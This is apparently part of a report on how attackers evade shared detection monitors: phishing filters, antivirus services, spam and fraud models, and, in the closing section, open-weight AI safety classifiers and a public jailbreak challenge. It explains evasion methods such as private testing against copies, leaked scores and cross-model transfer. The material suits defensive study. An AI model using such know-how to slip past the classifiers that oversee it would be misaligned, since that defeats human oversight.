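Before loading a page, Chrome also compared its address with Google's lists of known phishing and malware sites. If the page then scored 0.5 or more on the local filter, Chrome sent the address to Google's servers and blocked the page only if they confirmed that it was phishing. If the page scored lower, Chrome displayed it normally and did not send Google the address for a closer look. Google could still find the page by other means and add it to its lists. The researchers served the altered pages from their own web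 server, so their test shows that the pages passed the filter but not how long a real phishing page would have survived.

This reporting also makes testing less private. An attacker who tests a page in an ordinary copy of Chrome sends the page's address to Google whenever the local filter flags it. To keep the tests secret, the attacker has to run the filter without that connection. This takes some skill, but once one person has done it, others can use the result.

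### The filter in later years

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) report in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers* that Google retrained the filter's weights every day. But the version they studied still had 2,130 rules and still hashed its features in a way that let outsiders guess them. The researchers recovered 88 percent of the hashed features in about half the time it had taken to recover 80.5 percent in 2016.

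The filter flagged only 305 of 3,000 unaltered phishing pages. Three attacks then targeted those 305. One used the filter's rules and their weights, another used the rules without the weights, and the third used only the score the filter gave each version of a page. Each attack got all 305 pages past the filter without changing how they looked, usually in less than a second.

The attack that used only scores most closely resembles probing a hosted service. For 298 of the pages, altering existing parts was enough. The other seven also needed new parts, and the hardest took 1,032 additions before its score fell below 0.5. The researchers ran the search on their own computer, but on a hosted service each score check along the way would have left a flagged query in the vendor's log.

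Lei and colleagues also tested whether the altered pages would pass TrafficLight, a phishing filter from the security company BitDefender. They had no information about how TrafficLight worked, and part of its processing ran on BitDefender's servers. TrafficLight flagged only 32 of the 305 original pages, so the researchers could measure transfer only on altered versions of those 32.

| What the attacker used against Chrome's filter | Passed Chrome's filter | Also passed TrafficLight |
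|---|---|---|
| Rules and weights | 305 of 305 | 0 of 32 |
| Rules without weights | 305 of 305 | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Scores only | 305 of 305 | 26 of 32 (81%) |

The attacker who knew the most about Chrome's filter did worst against TrafficLight. With full knowledge, that attacker could make a few precise changes that mattered only to Chrome's rules, while the attacker who saw only scores made more changes, and more general ones. Detailed knowledge of one monitor may therefore help little against another, unless the attacker deliberately changes more than is needed to evade the first. With only 32 pages, the true rate for the last attack could plausibly be between about 65 and 91 percent. Lei and colleagues suggest that the two filters may use similar features, but they could not check this.

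They also proposed a defence called Pelican, which compares the structure of each new page with that of recently detected phishing pages. In their test it caught all 915 altered pages, three versions of each original, but the original was always available for comparison. A phisher who tests in private doesn't have to publish a page until it passes, so Pelican may have nothing to compare it with. It would work better against phishers who reuse a design that someone has already caught.

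By 2023 Google had added a second local filter, which classifies a shrunken screenshot of the page. In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*, Miao, Feng and colleagues collected 135 phishing pages that this filter flagged, and all 135 passed after slight changes to their appearance. Preparing each page took an average of 10.7 minutes on a laptop processor. Only 20 of the pages also needed changes to get past the older filter, on which the 2016 method still worked seven years later.

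An altered page is useful to a phisher only if it still fools people. Miao and colleagues showed 23 computer science students a mix of altered and original pages for five seconds each and asked them to point out any altered areas. The students correctly identified alterations in 34 percent of the altered pages but also reported them in 33 percent of the originals, so they could hardly tell the two apart even though they knew what to look for.

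The same study suggests that the image filter was not hard to repair. After the researchers retrained it on 50 of the altered pages, it caught all the other 85. Without retraining, it caught 92 of the 135 when the researchers smoothed the screenshots first. But they had prepared these pages before adding the defences. A phisher with a copy of the repaired filter could start again. Miao and colleagues expect attackers to do so and recommend retraining the filter regularly.

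Google has since moved more of the checking to its servers. In March 2024 it announced that Chrome would check addresses against Google's current list in real time, because the copy stored on each computer could be 30 to 60 minutes old and the average malicious site existed for less than 10 minutes. In May 2025 it announced that Chrome would run a language model, Gemini Nano, on the computers of users who had chosen the Enhanced Protection setting. The model checks suspicious pages for signs of technical-support scams, and Google's servers use the results to decide whether to warn the user. An attacker can still study the local model, but can't find out whether a page would trigger a warning without contacting Google.

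*PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) presents a browser extension that uses a small language model to read a page's source code and decide whether it is phishing, entirely on the user's machine. This design does not need to send anyone's browsing to a server, but it gives every phisher who installs the extension a complete copy of the filter to test pages against.

### What phishers do in practice

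Researchers carried out all of these attacks on Chrome's filter, and they do not report criminals doing the same. To find out what phishers do, Apruzzese and colleagues studied a commercial phishing detector that uses deep learning. In July 2022 its results were uncertain for some 9,000 phishing pages, which were sent to human analysts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team then looked closely at a sample of 100 pages that seemed evasive.

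The phishers had used simple, decades-old tricks, such as changing the style of a company's name or stretching its logo. Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), which announces a talk by two members of the team, counts 11 such tactics. The team found no sign that anyone had calculated the changes from a model's gradients, but their presentation leaves open whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

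The 100 pages show that crude tricks can confuse a modern detector, but they don't show that sophisticated attacks are rare, partly because of how the detector selected them. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this type, which compares each page with the websites of well-known brands and calculates how confident it is that the page is an imitation. It flags the page as phishing if its confidence is above an upper threshold and lets the page pass if its confidence is below a lower one. Analysts see only the pages in between. If a phisher had tested a page in private until it scored well below the lower threshold, analysts would never see it.

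Draganovic and colleagues also tested whether people are deceived by real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. They showed the pages to 126 participants without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived almost everyone, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. A count of evasions can therefore exaggerate the harm, because some pages that get past the detector are unlikely to fool people.

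A 2021 contest shows how far a skilled attacker can get without a copy of the detector to practise on. The security company CUJO AI built phishing detectors specially for the contest, according to Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021). CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) explains that contestants had to alter phishing pages to get past the detectors without changing how the pages looked, using as few queries as possible.

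Apruzzese and colleagues analysed the submissions and found that the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of web pages and detectors. The winners were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team was the first. The number of queries is therefore an incomplete measure of an attacker's effort, since a team can send fewer by spending more time thinking. An attacker with a private copy of the detector has no reason to limit queries, and could replace much of that expertise with trial and error.

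Later studies of real phishing pages also found attackers using simple tactics. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven detectors, which recognise imitations by their appearance, on about 451,000 phishing pages that criminals had put online between July 2021 and July 2023. The detectors did markedly worse on these pages than on the curated collections their designers had used. One detector, PhishZoo, caught 78 percent of phishing pages but also flagged 93 percent of legitimate ones.

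Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 of the detectors' failures by hand. Some pages had no logo or had one in a different colour, while others lacked the login form that a detector checked for. In a separate controlled test on research models, they altered logos from 110 popular websites and found that alterations designed to fool one detector could also fool others. The failures on real pages are harder to interpret. A phisher may leave out a logo to evade a detector or out of carelessness, and a detector may also fail because a brand has changed its logo since the detector's designers compiled their list.

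Neither kind of test shows how a complete system would perform. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) object that most earlier work attacked individual neural networks instead of whole detectors. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, comes closer to measuring this with a ten-month study of phishing emails that got past every security layer at five companies and that employees then reported. Some of the senders used cloaking, which shows an automated scanner something other than what the intended victim sees. Cloaking requires no knowledge of the decision boundary, because the monitor never sees the harmful page. The study shows that several layers together can fail, but not how often they do, because it covers only emails that got through.

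### Services that test malware in secret

Malware authors face a wider range of monitors than phishers who target Chrome users, because victims use many different antivirus products. An author can buy the products and test a file on each, but installing and updating dozens of them takes work. Legitimate scanning websites check a file with many products at once, but they share those files with antivirus companies, so an author who uses one exposes the malware to them before releasing it.

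Criminal testing services also let attackers check whether antivirus software would detect their malware, but without sharing the files. The best-documented is Scan4You, which operated from at least 2009 until 2016. According to the US Department of Justice, it charged hackers for these checks and promised not to pass the files on. It had at least thousands of users. In 2018 a federal court in Virginia sentenced one of its operators, Ruslans Bondars, to 14 years in prison.

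According to the Justice Department, one Scan4You customer tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops in the United States, along with about 70 million addresses, phone numbers and other personal details. One retailer spent about $292 million as a result. The department said another customer used Scan4You while developing Citadel, malware that infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses. For sentencing, the court put the total loss at $20.5 billion.

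These figures show that serious criminals valued private testing, but not how much damage the testing caused. Without the service, some of the malware might still have got past victims' antivirus software, or its authors might have tested it on products they bought themselves. Isolating the service's effect would require comparing tested malware with similar untested malware, and the court documents do not include such a comparison.

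Similar services continued to operate after Scan4You closed. In May 2025 US and Dutch authorities took down AVCheck, which the Dutch police described as one of the largest services of its kind. The US Justice Department announced that four web domains connected with AVCheck and related services had been seized. Some of the services sold crypting, which disguises malware to make it harder for antivirus software to recognise. Investigators had made undercover purchases and, according to the department, found email addresses and other data that linked the services to known ransomware groups.

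An attacker who combines the two services can disguise a file, test it and disguise it again. Suppose each new version has a one-in-ten chance of passing every product the attacker cares about. With 22 versions, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one will pass. If the attacker tested them on a legitimate scanning website, antivirus companies would receive every failed version and could use it to improve their products before the attacker found one that worked. A criminal service doesn't share the failed versions with these companies, so the first version they see may be the one that has already passed.

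Private testing thus removes the cost that Debenedetti and colleagues attach to flagged queries, and it leaves no history for stateful detection to examine. The number of tries depends only on the attacker's time and the price of a test. What an attacker cannot learn depends on where the test takes place:

| Where the attacker tests | What the vendor sees | What remains uncertain after a pass |
|---|---|---|
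| Chrome's local filters, cut off from Google | Nothing | Whether Google's servers will list the page |
| A criminal testing service | Little or nothing | How the products respond when the file runs, and whether they have changed since |
| A legitimate scanning website | Every file | The same, and whether vendors have already learned from the file |
| A victim's own system | The attempt, if the product reports it | Whether the next victim has the same protection |

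Even a criminal service may not keep every test secret. The security company Trend Micro, which helped investigate Scan4You, later explained that the service had also checked web addresses against the company's reputation system. Those checks had to go to Trend Micro's servers, where its researchers noticed them and traced them to the operators.

The testing services checked files against dozens of products from different companies, so they are not a simple example of harm from one shared monitor. If anything, they show how an attacker can overcome diversity when all the products are available for testing. Sharing still matters, because millions of customers use each product. The results of one set of tests therefore apply to any victim who uses one of the products, and the attacker doesn't have to find out which product protects which company.

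### One weakness in a widely sold model

In 2019, researchers at the Australian company Skylight Cyber studied a copy of an antivirus product from Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought. The product used a model to judge files before they ran. The researchers found that the model was strongly biased towards files resembling one particular harmless program. Adding material from that program to a malicious file often made the model classify it as safe, and the malware still worked.

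The same addition worked on very different malicious files. Skylight Cyber reported that the addition got all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 past the model, and close to 90 percent of a larger set of 384. This is a severe kind of failure for a shared monitor, because a criminal who found the weakness once could have reused it across malware programs and customers.

Within days, Cylance denied that the method was a universal bypass and said that it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, under certain circumstances. The company had already corrected the scores calculated on its own servers, and announced that a software update would reach customers' computers automatically over the following days. It also removed the features that were easiest to exploit and changed the model so that a few features could no longer dominate its verdict.

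Both accounts can be correct. Skylight Cyber showed that a single addition defeated the model on most of the files it tried, but other parts of the product might still have stopped some of that malware once it ran. The evidence comes from researchers' tests, not attacks on customers, so it shows how widely one weakness could be exploited but not how much harm it did. Sharing one model also helped with the repair, although only the fix on Cylance's own servers took effect for everyone at once.

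Attackers can get malware past a filter by fooling a component other than the model that recognises malware. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines the checks that Gmail runs on email attachments. A model called Magika first identifies each file's type, and Gmail uses the result to choose a malware scanner. Google has published Magika, so anyone can practise on it. By changing only 13 bytes of a malicious file, the researchers made Magika misidentify it in 90 percent of cases. Some of the malware then went to the wrong scanner, and the researchers successfully sent malicious files through Gmail.

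Here an attacker can do most of the search in private even though Gmail is a hosted service. The paper also considers an attacker who tries random changes instead of using gradients, keeping whichever works best. Trying more candidates at each step helped the gradient-based attack only up to a point, because the gradient already pointed to the most useful changes. The researchers worked with Google's engineers to develop a more robust version of Magika, which Gmail now uses. Even attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded against this version only 20 percent of the time. The collaboration let Google repair the model without waiting for criminals to exploit the weakness.

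### What limits the damage

Updates can limit how long an attacker benefits from testing a private copy. The attacker can always download the new version and test again, so an update is most useful if it makes the old knowledge worthless. Google changed the weights in Chrome's filter every day, but the rules stayed similar enough for a method from 2016 to work in 2023. Cylance's repair went further by removing features that the attack depended on.

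Updates also help only if they arrive before the attacker has finished. A phisher may need a page to survive for only a few minutes or hours, in which case retraining the filter overnight comes too late to stop that page, although it can protect people from the next one. Updates are more useful against malware meant to stay on a computer for months, because the antivirus product can rescan the file after learning to recognise it.

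Behavioural checks examine what a program does when it runs, such as encrypting hundreds of documents or sending passwords to an unfamiliar server. An attacker can change a file's appearance without affecting its purpose, but ransomware still has to encrypt data. Services that only scan files can't show whether malware would pass these checks, but an attacker can find out by installing the full product on a spare computer. This takes longer than scanning a file. Behavioural checks may detect some malware only after it has done its damage.

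Several layers can protect against a weakness in one of them, provided that an attacker can't test them all together. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a discussion in which Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that attackers need more resources to build a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious marks in common than to calculate a change that fools a model. If every file carries the same addition, as in the Cylance case, a vendor that finds one can search for the rest.

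The layers that help most are those an attacker can't test in private. Google's servers can compare a suspicious page with reports from other users, and an attacker has to contact those servers to learn the result. But the more of the decision a vendor moves to its servers, the more it has to know about what its customers read, open and install. A company that refuses to send its files to an outside vendor, or a person who doesn't want to share their browsing, has to rely on the part of the monitor that an attacker can also obtain and test.

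## Filters in use that attackers must test in public: spam, account abuse and payment fraud

Spammers and card thieves cannot run their own copies of Facebook's spam filter or a bank's fraud model, so they have to test what gets through on the operator's own system. They can lose an account or a card if a test fails. The operator also controls what they see afterwards, and can delay the result or make it misleading.

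### The cycle of attack and response at Facebook

Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System* (2011), described how Facebook checked what its users did for signs of phishing, spam and fake accounts. In March 2011 the system made 25 billion checks a day. Its designers thought of each attack as a cycle with four phases:

- Attack: the attack is running and Facebook has not noticed it.
- Detect: Facebook has noticed the attack but is still preparing a response, for example by training a model.
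- Defence: the response works, but the attacker does not yet know this.
- Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is changing the attack to get around the response.

The attacker profits during the first two phases, so Facebook tries to shorten them and lengthen the other two.

In one phishing attack on Facebook, a few accounts sent messages linking to a page that collected passwords. The attacker took over the accounts of people who fell for it and used them to send more messages, so the attack grew exponentially within a couple of hours. Facebook detected it in hour 8 and responded immediately. Over the following hours, it improved the response and returned accounts to their owners, and the number of messages fell as the attacker ran out of accounts. Delay did more harm here than in payment fraud, because the attacker could use each stolen account to steal others.

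For this reason, Stein and colleagues often cared more about speed than accuracy. They would rather have a false positive rate of 2 percent today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than 1 percent tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Acting today would wrongly affect about 20 people, compared with about 1,000 if they waited.

They aimed to end attacks by making them unprofitable. To illustrate how each phase contributes, with invented numbers, suppose an attack earns $500 an hour for 12 hours, then loses $100 an hour for 2 hours until the attacker notices that it has stopped working. Changing the attack then costs $3,000.

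| What Facebook changes | Earned while the attack works | Wasted before the attacker notices | Cost of changing the attack | Profit per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $6,000 | $200 | $3,000 | $2,800 |
| Hides its response for another 24 hours | $6,000 | $2,600 | $3,000 | $400 |
| Detects and responds in half the time | $3,000 | $200 | $3,000 | −$200 |
| Relies on features that cost twice as much to change | $6,000 | $200 | $6,000 | −$200 |

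Hiding the defender's response helps because the attacker keeps paying for an attack that no longer works. But the response has to stay hidden for 30 hours to remove the whole profit, and a careful attacker may notice it much sooner.

### Hidden responses and withheld feedback

Facebook could let a suspected phishing account still see its own messages while hiding them from everyone else. The attacker might check whether messages arrive by sending them to a second account. Stein and colleagues call such test accounts attack canaries and say that Facebook tried to subvert them. It could do this by continuing to deliver messages to accounts it has linked to the attacker. The test would then falsely show that the attack works, which can hurt the attacker more than getting no result, because they keep using a version that fails.

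A hidden response is hard on honest users whom the system suspects by mistake. Their messages disappear, and they don't appeal because they don't know anything is wrong. Facebook handled some unwanted behaviour openly. For example, it explained the rules to real users who sent friend requests to many strangers, because most of them did not realise they were bothering anyone. Secrecy makes more sense when the operator is confident it is dealing with an attacker.

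Some of a filter's responses cannot be hidden from the attacker. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, shows the attacker that something has raised suspicion, and it may not stop the attack. Stein and colleagues report that the Koobface malware got many owners of infected computers to solve Facebook's CAPTCHAs by warning them that the computer would otherwise shut down.

Elie Bursztein, who worked on abuse prevention at Google, similarly advised operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible, as late as possible. In *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), he warned against returning detailed error codes or confidence values. He also recommended limiting how often anyone can test a system, but noted that such limits had helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

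David Freeman of Facebook gave the same advice about feedback at a conference in May 2018, according to Parker-Wood (2018), *USENIX Security and AI Networking Conference ScAINet 2018*. Freeman had previously led anti-abuse teams at LinkedIn. The abstract of the talk, *You Can't Just Turn the Crank* (Freeman, 2018), lists stopping adversaries from learning a classifier among the main practical problems.

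Freeman also pointed out that testing a new monitor can reveal it to attackers. Companies usually try a change on a small group of users and compare them with everyone else. If spam drops in the test group, the spammers may have given up, or they may have used the test to work out how to avoid the new monitor. Freeman suggested running the monitor in shadow mode instead, where it records what it would have flagged but takes no action. Attackers then learn nothing about the monitor before launch, but the operator can't see how they will react to it.

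Withholding feedback works well on social networks because the network can block a message without the sender noticing. A shop can hide why it declined a payment, but the buyer still sees that the payment was declined.

### Features that are costly to change

The Mutate phase lasts longer if the monitor relies on things that attackers find hard to change. Text is a poor choice because, according to Stein's (2011) talk *Protecting the Graph*, attackers can change it even more easily than domains and web addresses. Early phishing messages on Facebook had predictable subject lines, and when Facebook filtered these, attackers added punctuation, formatting codes and images.

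Facebook then used the internet addresses the messages came from, along with users' spam reports. To get around this, attackers needed botnets (networks of infected computers) or proxies in many countries. That requirement ended this attack, but other attackers soon adopted those tools. Attackers with stolen passwords also began to log in through proxies and botnets, which weakened phishing classifiers that relied on location. When malware runs on the victim's own computer, the address is the victim's, so it doesn't help detect the attack. A feature therefore raises attackers' expenses only until they can buy a cheap way around it.

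Features based on more data are harder to manipulate but take longer to compute. Facebook could update a simple count, such as how often users had posted a link in the past hour, within 10 to 15 milliseconds, but took up to a day to update the number of different users who had posted it. An attacker can post a link a thousand times from one account, but needs a thousand accounts to make it look as if a thousand people posted it. In the phishing attack that Facebook caught in hour 8, a feature that took a day to update would have come too late.

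Facebook's engineers later found that attackers had learned individual features of the system. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook's DEC AI framework took down hundreds of millions of fake accounts* (2019), the company's earlier models used a fairly small set of hand-coded features, such as an account's age and number of friends. Attackers responded by letting accounts age before using them to post harmful content.

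The replacement, Deep Entity Classification (DEC), looks at the accounts, groups and devices connected to an account. Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep Entity Classification* that attackers can control how many friend requests they send but not how many their friends send. DEC uses more than 20,000 features of this kind. In a one-month evaluation, abusive accounts made up 3.8 percent of accounts on Facebook, compared with an estimated 5.2 percent without DEC, a reduction of 27 percent.

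Xu and colleagues saw no sign of adaptation during that month. Facebook had reported that attackers adapted to earlier detection systems within hours, but it had received no such reports about DEC, which had been running for more than two years. Xu and colleagues suggest that the connected features take too much effort to manipulate. This is some of the best evidence from a deployed system that the choice of features affects how fast attackers adapt, although it comes from the company that built the system. A month may also be too short to rule out slow adaptation by attackers who build up networks of accounts that befriend one another.

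Published enforcement figures don't show how often attackers test filters. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says the company blocks millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day, and that totals vary with what adversaries do. These totals don't distinguish accounts created to send spam from those created to test the filter. If the total falls, attackers may have given up or found a way past the filter.

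### The scores that leaked from Proofpoint's filter

The researchers who copied Proofpoint's email filter relied on scores in email headers, the kind of information that Bursztein warned against revealing. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry on this weakness in the official US database of software vulnerabilities, covers versions of Proofpoint Email Protection up to September 2019.

Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented the attack at a security conference in 2019 and published their code with a short description, *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019). Neither this description nor AVID's public record of AI vulnerabilities (2023) shows how many malicious emails they tried on the live system or how often they succeeded.

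Proofpoint rated the problem low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), it said the leaked number was a spam engine's interim score, which the product did not use directly to block spam. The engine played no part in blocking viruses or malware. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient.

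These facts limit how useful the copy was, but they don't contradict the researchers. An attacker who has copied one layer knows how to get past that layer, and some customers may have had little other protection. The newer engine adds diversity to a shared service, because an email that passes for one recipient may not pass for the next. It also makes a copy go out of date quickly.

Proofpoint's response lists settings changes rather than a patch. Some customers' mail servers returned undeliverable messages to the sender with the scores still attached, so Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects mail to invalid addresses before it reaches those servers. Customers could also remove the scores from headers without losing protection.

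Leaving the fix to customers is a weak remedy for a shared monitor, because an attacker can still collect scores from any customer that has not changed its settings. The vendor can protect all its customers only by removing the scores for everyone or by making one company's scores less useful for predicting another's.

### Shared fraud models and card testing

Several shared monitors may check the same card payment. The shop may use a service such as Stripe's Radar, and Visa and Mastercard score payments on their networks for fraud risk. The bank that issued the card may use a product such as Falcon, which FICO sells to many banks and trains on their pooled data. A thief whose payment fails usually can't tell which monitor blocked it, or whether the card had expired.

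Thieves with long lists of stolen card numbers often make small payments to find out which cards still work. Payment companies routinely warn shops about this practice, called card testing. It mostly probes the card, not the fraud monitor. In the invented monitor with a threshold of 75, a $1 payment on a first attempt scores 0.06 + 9, or about 9. If it passes, the thief knows that the card works but has learned nothing about where the boundary is. To find the boundary, the thief would have to try payments close to it, which are large enough to attract attention, and might lose a working card.

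Card testing is strong evidence that criminals test in bulk when each test takes little money or effort, but only weak evidence that they map the boundaries of fraud models. Public reports of card testing do not separate bulk testing from this kind of mapping, and a payment company might find it hard to do so even with its own records.

A service shared by many shops may notice card testing that no single shop could. Suppose a thief tests five cards at each of 200 shops, and three of every five no longer work. Each shop also has 100 honest small payments that day, of which 2 percent fail. The shop would expect two failures and sees about five, but chance alone produces five or more about one day in twenty. Across all 200 shops, the expected number of failures is 400, give or take about 20, and the thief adds 600, far more than chance would explain.

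But the service has to know which shops to combine. If it handles 20 million small payments a day, it expects 400,000 failures, with normal variation of about 600, so the thief's 600 extra failures don't stand out. Combining data across shops helps only if something links the tests, such as the same device, the same timing or card numbers from the same stolen batch.

### Experiments with bank fraud models

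A fraudster who wants to avoid public tests can practise on a model trained on other data. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) measured how well this would work. It used two sets of real transactions from a large banking group, one from 2012–13 and one from 2014–15, each with more than 50,000 customers and about half a million transactions. Both sets contained only legitimate transactions, so the researchers worked with bank experts to add artificial frauds.

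The simulated fraudster had taken over customers' online banking and could see a month of each victim's transactions. The fraudster trained a practice model on the older data and made only the transfers that this model classified as legitimate. The bank had trained its detector on the newer data and investigated the 1 percent of transactions that the detector rated most suspicious, about as many as its staff could check.

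A detector of this kind checks a transfer against the customer's history, such as how much they sent in the past day, week and month. The fraudster could choose the amount and the time but could not change that history or hide that the recipient was new. The table compares two plans against six detectors and gives the share of ordinary artificial frauds that each detector had missed in earlier tests.

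| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Up to 20 transfers of €2,500: passed | Victims with a flagged transfer | Up to 5 transfers of €15,000: passed | Victims with a flagged transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
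| Hybrid with analysts' feedback | 10.3% | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| Banksealer, in use at the bank | 88.5% | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

Banksealer let 95 percent of the smaller transfers pass, but it also missed 88.5 percent of frauds that nobody had designed to evade it (first column). The researchers had left it with the bank's own settings, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious. The random forest is more informative because it missed fewer than 4 percent of ordinary frauds but more than 60 percent of those designed using the practice model. The two sets of frauds differed in other ways too, but a gap that large suggests that practising on a different model helps attackers a great deal.

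Even so, the random forest flagged at least one transfer for 93 percent of victims when the fraudster planned twenty. The researchers' loss figures, which reach €16 million for the larger transfers, include every transfer that passed, even if the bank had flagged another from the same account. A bank that freezes an account after the first alarm would lose less. A fraudster who needs many transfers to pass is much worse off here than one who needs only a single large transfer.

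More knowledge did not always help the fraudster. When the fraudster had the bank's own training data, the random forest passed 57 percent of the smaller transfers and the hybrid detector 45 percent, both lower than when the fraudster knew less. The paper's summary gives an evasion range of 60 to 100 percent, but some results in its tables are below that. With an exact copy of the detector, however, the fraudster avoided every alarm and in the worst case took about €23 million of the €24 million targeted.

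For a shared fraud model, that difference matters more than the individual rates. A fraudster who gets an exact copy of the model at one bank could plan transfers with near certainty at any other bank that uses it in the same way, if they can also see the victims' histories there. The experiment did not test this. It also does not show how well practice on one bank's customers carries over to another's, because both sets of data came from the same banking group.

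An earlier study, *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018), used data from one of Italy's largest banks and also found that fraudsters could evade detection by imitating customers' habits. Neither study involved a detector that responded during the attack. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) notes that researchers have developed most attacks against static systems, while bank fraud detection deals with a continuous stream of transactions.

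### A boundary that everyone knows

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. Because this threshold is public, anyone who wants to avoid the report can do so without probing, by making several smaller deposits, a practice called structuring.

Congress responded in 1986 by making structuring itself an offence, even if the money was legally earned, and banks must report customers they suspect of it. This is a second monitor aimed at people who stay just under the first one's threshold. It relies on a pattern of deposits over time, which is harder to change than the size of one deposit. If a bank flags anyone who deposits more than $10,000 in cash within 30 days, someone with $100,000 needs about nine months to deposit it without being flagged, instead of one day.

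Attackers can save time by using several banks, since each bank sees only its own transactions. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and learned that it would have to report a large cash payment, so he went to several banks and bought cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

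The second monitor also raises false alarms, because a restaurant that takes in $9,000 in cash every week looks much like someone avoiding a report. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that investigators had enforced the structuring law mainly against people whose money came from legal sources. A monitor that treats closeness to the boundary as a sign of guilt will flag many people who are close to it for other reasons.

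The Treasury also publishes counts of the reports that banks file about suspected structuring. These counts include only what banks notice and choose to report, so they can't show how many people split deposits successfully, or whether publishing the threshold made evasion more common than keeping it secret would have.

### Reuse of a gap and sight of the tests

A common fraud model lets a thief reuse a gap at many banks, but it also lets the banks notice the thief sooner. Which effect is larger depends mostly on delay. Suppose N banks share a model with a gap, and a thief succeeds s times a day at each. An alarm follows after k reported frauds, customers take L days to report a fraud, and the repair takes R days. The number of successes before the repair is roughly

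banks acting separately: N × (k + s × (L + R))

banks pooling reports: k + N × s × (L + R)

Pooling means that k frauds are needed once in total rather than at every bank, but it doesn't reduce the second term, which still grows with the number of banks. The table shows the effect of slow reporting, assuming forty banks, one successful fraud a day at each, an alarm after ten reports and a two-day repair.

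| Time customers take to report | Successes if banks act separately | Successes if they pool reports | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 480 | 90 | 81% |
| 20 days | 1,280 | 890 | 30% |

Many people notice a fraudulent payment only when they read their statement, so a vendor that waits for confirmed fraud loses much of the benefit of its wide view. It does better if it can act on attackers' testing, which it sees immediately, although it then has to accept more false alarms. Facebook likewise put speed ahead of accuracy.

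Regulators have considered common suppliers mainly as a source of simultaneous failure. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In October the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities from the major economies, listed dependence on a few AI suppliers among the vulnerabilities to monitor and found that authorities' monitoring was still at an early stage. These warnings support the general concern about monoculture, but they don't measure how often criminals find a gap in one bank's fraud model and use it at another.

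Measuring that would require records that link the same method of evasion across banks, with the dates of the first test, the first success, the first report and the fix. It would also require knowing which banks used the same version of a model and which thresholds they set. Fraud vendors and card networks hold some of these records, but publishing them could help criminals and embarrass clients. Public data on fraud losses can't replace them, because a total doesn't show whether banks lost money through the same gap or different ones.

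## AI monitors in use: how widely they are shared and who has probed them

Some of the monitors that AI developers and their customers use are free to download. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are safety classifiers with open weights, and each company made its classifier by further training one of its own open models. If a chatbot operator uses one of them unchanged, an attacker can practise on an exact copy. It is hard to tell from download counts how many institutions share such a classifier, because one company may download it fifty times for automated tests while another downloads it once and uses it to check millions of messages.

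OpenAI also offers developers a free hosted moderation service that returns a verdict and a score for each category of harm. Such scores made classifiers much easier to copy in the extraction experiments, although OpenAI can record every query sent to the service.

AI companies also monitor their own models. Google Cloud, for example, refers to classifiers that help protect its Gemini models from misuse. When many businesses build products on one company's model, their users may all face the same safeguards.

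In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a demonstration version of one such monitor, the classifiers it had developed to guard Claude. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them using the same approach on every level. Participants could see when they had passed a level and faced no penalty for failing, whereas a customer who did the same to the real service could lose their account.

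### AI-text detectors in universities

Many universities use a monitor that estimates how much of an essay an AI model wrote. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism software, added such a detector to its products in 2023. Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports that the company has more than 16,000 customers across all its products, in 185 countries and territories, but does not state how many use the detector. From October 2025 to April 2026, the detector checked 38.2 million submissions from higher education in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, 33 million of them American.

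The detector gave 19.4 percent of the American submissions an AI-writing score above 80 percent, compared with about 10 percent in the other two countries. These figures include human writing flagged by mistake and leave out AI writing the detector missed. Differences in evasion could therefore explain part of the gap between countries.

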